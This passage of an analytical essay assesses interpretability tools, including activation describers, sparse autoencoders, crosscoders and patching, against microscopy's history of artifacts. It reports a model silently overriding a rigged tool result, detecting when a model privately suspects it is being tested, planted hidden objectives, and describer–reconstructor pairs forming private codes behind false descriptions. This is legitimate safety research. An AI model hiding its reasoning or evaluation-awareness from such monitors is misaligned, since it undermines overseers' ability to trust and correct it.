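In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active on the original question, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. They also found strong agreement between descriptions and autoencoder features in general, though they find this agreement hard to measure because the descriptions are more specific.

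These two methods are less independent than Skaer's microscopes. Both start from the activations of the same network and are trained to reproduce as much of each activation as possible, so both will tend to miss features that contribute little to it. Language models also write or grade most of the text involved. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of many passages, and the team trained the describer to produce those summaries from activations. The describer can therefore learn what Claude would guess about a passage, and a Claude model grading the result may find it convincing because it would make a similar guess.

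Another of the team's cases has better evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote any of it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The team suspected faulty training examples, and found some that paired English translations of foreign prompts with replies still in the original language. The training data does not depend on the activations or the describer, so an error in the describer could not have produced those examples.

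### Whose knowledge a description contains

A describer is a language model with extensive knowledge of its own, so a correct description may come from the describer rather than from the target, the network under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier tools for this problem. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the describer while it processes a question about that activation. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the describer to answer such questions. In the standard benchmark, the describer has to state a fact about something the target has just read, such as the currency of the United States.

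Li and colleagues gave a describer only the original text, without any activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 64% correct, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 38%. With the similarly sized Ministral 8B, it scored 68%, against 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a tool extracts anything from the activations that isn't already in the text.

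The researchers then invented people, trained a target on their biographies, and asked the describer for facts such as nationality and favourite food. When the facts fitted the names, so that someone could guess a person's country from the name, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. In a third version both the people and the facts were imaginary, and the table averages its scores over six kinds of fact.

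| Which model had learned the imaginary facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 35% | 24% |
| Describer only | 37% | 27% |

Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, because the researchers allowed at most ten possible answers per kind of fact when they trained the describer, and Patchscopes gets many attempts at each question. But the scores are about the same whether or not the target had learned the facts, so the tools failed the null test in the bottom row.

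Newer tools do somewhat better. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained describers on a broader mixture of tasks and gave them a version of the same test. These describers had not learned about the imaginary people, yet accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without the training to about 14% with all of it. Accuracy reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, but the choice of training mixture made no measurable difference there. The describers do seem to recover some knowledge that exists only in the target's weights, but most of their answers were still wrong.

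*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports trials of publicly released describers of this kind. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and they invented details when pressed to be specific. Many apparent successes were explained by the describer recovering and paraphrasing the text near the activation, which anyone can read without an interpretability tool. Describers can do this because most of their training consists of predicting words near the activation.

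This possibility matters for one of the main uses of Anthropic's tool, detecting when Claude suspects that it is being tested without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample 50 tokens of a transcript and flag it if any of the 50 descriptions mentions a test. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests. If false alarms were independent across tokens, a 4% rate per transcript would mean fewer than one false alarm per thousand tokens. The rate was higher for real tests, and rewriting them to look more realistic lowered it. But both changes would also happen if the describer were only recognising text that looks like a test, whatever the target had concluded. The team also altered the activations directly, leaving the prompt unchanged, and the measure again moved as they predicted, but the describer might have been describing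 what they had added.

Anthropic has nonetheless given such tools a larger role in its safety work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it out, so they are harder to monitor by reading their output. The team finds translation into text tractable and already runs monitors based on it, but does not think the tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution seems right given the tests above.

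### False descriptions that reconstruct well

A natural language autoencoder has a built-in check, since a badly wrong description should give a bad reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this tests only whether the description contains enough information to identify the activation. A description could do that without explaining the activation, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot.

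*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much this matters on a released describer for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the claims made a noticeable difference. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended on the general topic.

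The 2% is a lower bound. In a control where the activation certainly contained a topic, a similar test detected that topic only 28% of the time. If the test is equally insensitive to specific claims, the true figure would be nearer 7 or 8%, which is still low. Linear probes also did worse on specifics, recovering specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist. Probes learn from labels rather than reconstruction, so they are a partly independent check, and their agreement with the test suggests that most of the specific facts were missing from the activations altogether.

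Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a related pattern. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. This rule is sensible, but neighbouring activations reflect nearly the same text and pass through the same describer, so errors can recur too. The team could also test the rule only on claims about the input text, not on the claims that matter most, which are about what the model is thinking.

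### Networks with known answers

Microscopists check an instrument on a lettered grid because they know what the image should show. Interpretability researchers can likewise check a method on data, or a network, in which they have planted the features.

For sparse autoencoders, the results depend heavily on how hard the planted problem is. Song and colleagues recovered a toy set of 16 features almost perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues, whose autoencoders with random parts scored well on standard measures, also ran a harder synthetic test. Their autoencoders captured 71% of the variation in the data but found only 9% of the true features. This can happen if a few common features account for most of the activity. Training mainly optimises reconstruction, but in this test good reconstruction was little evidence that the autoencoder had found the right features.

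Dingeto planted answers for the describers in short stories and marketplace listings made by filling the blanks in a template, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the describer and the reconstructor developed private codes, in which the describer wrote something false and the reconstructor relied on it. For example, if the describer always writes "mirror" when the story contains a lamp, the reconstructor can learn that "mirror" means lamp, and the score stays high although the description is wrong. In one case the code occupied a blank whose content the target had not yet read, so no true description of that content was possible.

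Dingeto exposed the codes by using a second reconstructor that had never received this describer's output. The share of coded claims that reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Van Fraassen suspected the same situation in microscopy, where people have adjusted two instruments until they agree. The natural test is a third instrument that nobody has adjusted.

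Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. These changes would break a code that depended on exact wording. A code in which a false statement stands for something else would probably survive, because "miroir" can carry the same signal as "mirror", so the test does not rule out Dingeto's kind of code.

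Dingeto's remedy is to change the target by adding small classifiers during its training that keep chosen content easy to read from its activations. In the planted stories, new describers then reported that content correctly almost every time, the codes disappeared, and the target's predictions barely worsened. On the pretrained model Pythia-160M, descriptions were true only about 45% of the time, but an independent probe could distinguish the true claims from the false ones very well. The method may be useful for monitoring future models, but it works only for content chosen in advance and cannot show whether a feature found in an ordinary model is genuine.

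Researchers have also planted whole behaviours. In 2025 an Anthropic team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a similar task to automated investigators. These did better with a natural language autoencoder than without one, and could succeed without seeing the data that had created the problem.

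Like the metal grid, which doesn't leak lipids, planted answers may lack the properties that make real cases difficult. Researchers usually build artificial data from sparse sums of directions, the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes, so success there may not carry over to a real network. Planted behaviours may also be too easy to find. In 2025 Julian Minder and coworkers found that training a model on one narrow subject leaves traces in its activations even on unrelated text, and that simple tools can read them. A method that finds a planted objective might therefore miss one that arose gradually in ordinary training. Failure is more informative than success, because a method that finds only 9% of the features in data built to suit it is unlikely to do better on data that may not suit it.

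### Changing a feature to see what happens

Ian Hacking trusted microscopes partly because experimenters can inject a cell under one and see the effect. Neural networks are much easier to intervene in than cells, since a researcher can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the network as usual.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and it ended the second with "rabbit". Descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans its rhymes. The team rewrote one of these descriptions, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the most common endings became "mouse" and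 "house". The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

The experiment shows that activations at that point influence the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the description was accurate. The change to the activations came from the reconstructor, which had learned to turn text into activations. A good reconstructor could steer the model towards a mouse even if the describer had never detected the rabbit. The team raised a related problem, that the change might only make the word "mouse" more likely. So they tried another case, in which the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers much more common, although the edit mentioned no numbers. A random change to the activations had less effect. A stricter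 control would be to edit an irrelevant word in the same description.

Interventions can also create the effect that they seem to reveal. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this can happen in activation patching, in which a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies part of an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. Copying a single direction can misleadingly seem to locate a feature precisely. Suppose the activation has two parts. Part u is 1 when the input mentions Mary and −1 when it mentions John, but no later layer uses it. Part w strongly affects the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies from the John run into the Mary run.

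| What the researcher copies | u afterwards | w afterwards | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u only | −1 | 0 | No |
| w only | 1 | 0 | No |
| The whole activation | −1 | 0 | No |
| The direction halfway between u and w | 0 | −1 | Yes |

Along the halfway direction, the two runs differ because of u. Copying that difference moves the activation equally along u and w, which switches on w even though neither input had used it. The patch changes the output just as it would if the direction stored the name, although the network never used that direction to do so. Makelov and colleagues call w a dormant pathway. They found examples of this effect in GPT-2 Small, including one in which a single direction had a strong effect in a layer where copying the whole activation did very little. Higgins and Daneo-Moore may have had the same problem with glycerol, which may have produced mesosomes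 rather than revealed them.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and coworkers, some of whom had developed the method for finding such directions, published a reply in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because explanations that everyone would accept could also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but they granted that the examples had advanced the field.

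The point about the definition has some merit, since a direction learned from data will nearly always include some part that has no effect on later layers, and that alone doesn't make the direction wrong. But the table suggests two easy checks that work however "illusion" is defined. The researcher can copy the whole activation, and can also remove the inactive part from the direction and repeat the intervention. If the effect appears only when the inactive part is included, the direction has probably opened a dormant pathway.

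A later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, lists the dormant pathway among several ways interventions can mislead. Removing a component that the network uses may change nothing, because another part compensates. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, and methods that match a network to an algorithm by intervening in it can succeed on random networks. The paper attributes this to overdetermination, in which several mechanisms may each be enough to produce a behaviour, and recommends more targeted interventions. An intervention is still better evidence than a correlation, but a single successful patch is not enough to show what the network uses a direction for.

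### Features that seemed unique to a chat model

Microbiologists became more confident that the mesosome was an artifact once they could explain how a slow fixative might fold a membrane. In 2025, Minder and coworkers gave the same kind of explanation for some puzzling features in chat models.

Companies make a chat model by further training a base model, which only predicts text. To see what the training changes, researchers use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from both models at once. Each of its features has one strength at each token but two directions, one for each model. Some features had a direction of almost zero length in the base model, and researchers took these to be concepts that chat training had introduced.

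Minder and coworkers showed that the sparsity penalty could produce such features by itself. For a feature with strength f and directions of length b in the base model and c in the chat model, the penalty is

λf(b + c)

This can go wrong in two ways. First, suppose a concept is present in both models, with size 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, and λ is 1. Training minimizes the squared error plus the penalty, so the concept's learned size in each model is its true size minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The chat model's size becomes 1.5 and the base model's becomes zero, so the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

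The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared concept into two features. If a concept has the same size in both models, with b = c = 1, the penalty for one shared feature is 2λf. The penalty for a chat-only feature and a separate base-only feature is λf each, which is also 2λf in total. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the chat-only half of a split pair looks like a concept new to the chat model.

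To find which features this had affected, Minder and coworkers measured how much of the base model's activations each supposedly chat-only feature could explain after rescaling. In Gemma 2 2B, many of these features were present in the base model too. The team then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features but doesn't penalize their strength. A split pair counts as two features toward that limit, so training favors a single shared feature. This crosscoder had far fewer false chat-only features and more genuine ones, including features for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse a request.

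Checking individual features matters because a plausible mechanism alone misled Palade and Claude about the Golgi apparatus. Minder and coworkers could test each feature, and some passed.

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that a much larger part of the field rests on an artifact of this sort. Researchers took up sparse autoencoders largely because of cases like a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames these mixed responses on flaws in InceptionV1's architecture and thinks weak tools exaggerated them. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. If Cammarata is right, only the exaggeration is an artifact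 in the microscopy sense, because the mixing caused by the architecture was really in the network. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models, where the case for superposition would need separate testing.

### Statistics and the limits of a unique answer

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses model-X knockoffs to control for the chance matches that turn up in a search through thousands of features. For each feature, the researcher generates a decoy, a column of numbers that has the same correlations with the other features but is made without using the labels the classifier will learn to predict. The researcher then trains the classifier on the features and decoys together. A useful feature should get more weight than its decoy. Because a useless feature should get less weight than its decoy as often as it gets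 more, the number of features with much less weight than their decoys estimates how many have much more by chance.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The procedure chooses a margin such that one plus the number of features that lose to their decoys by at least that margin, divided by the number that win by at least that margin, is at most 0.1. It kept 129 features, so at most 11 lost by the same margin, since 12/129 is about 0.09. About a tenth of the 129 should be false discoveries if the decoys mimic the features well. Enkhbayar generated the decoys as if feature values followed a bell curve, which is doubtful because the values are often exactly zero.

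Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 25% of the features examined carry real information and the rest are noise or spurious is too strong. The test measures whether a feature helps to predict the sentiment of film reviews, so a genuine feature for Hebrew script would fail it. A feature can also pass without being something the network learned. Heap and colleagues found features for single words in networks with random weights, and a feature for the word "awful" would help to predict a bad review in any network. Knockoffs guard well against chance findings, which are a different problem from an instrument that consistently produces false structure.

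*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often claim more than their kind of evidence can support. For example, if some activations predict that a model will refuse a request, a researcher can claim that refusal is readable from them. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect for the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the activations are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the mechanism will hold up against new attempts to get round it. Claims about what the model would have done on one particular prompt under a different internal state need even stronger evidence.

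They also ask researchers to show that their answers are identifiable, meaning that the evidence rules out every rival except trivial variants, such as the same features in another order. They illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. One of their examples is an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under stated assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it cannot separate them, however much data it has.

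Others prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps with a practical task. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task does little to show when a method will stop working, and much of the evidence above supports them. The describers that Li and colleagues tested looked useful until the target contained information that the describer lacked. However, a proof of identifiability applies only when its assumptions hold. Researchers can check in advance whether sentiment and topic vary separately in a set of texts, but they cannot directly check whether a large language model stores the two in the form that the proof requires.
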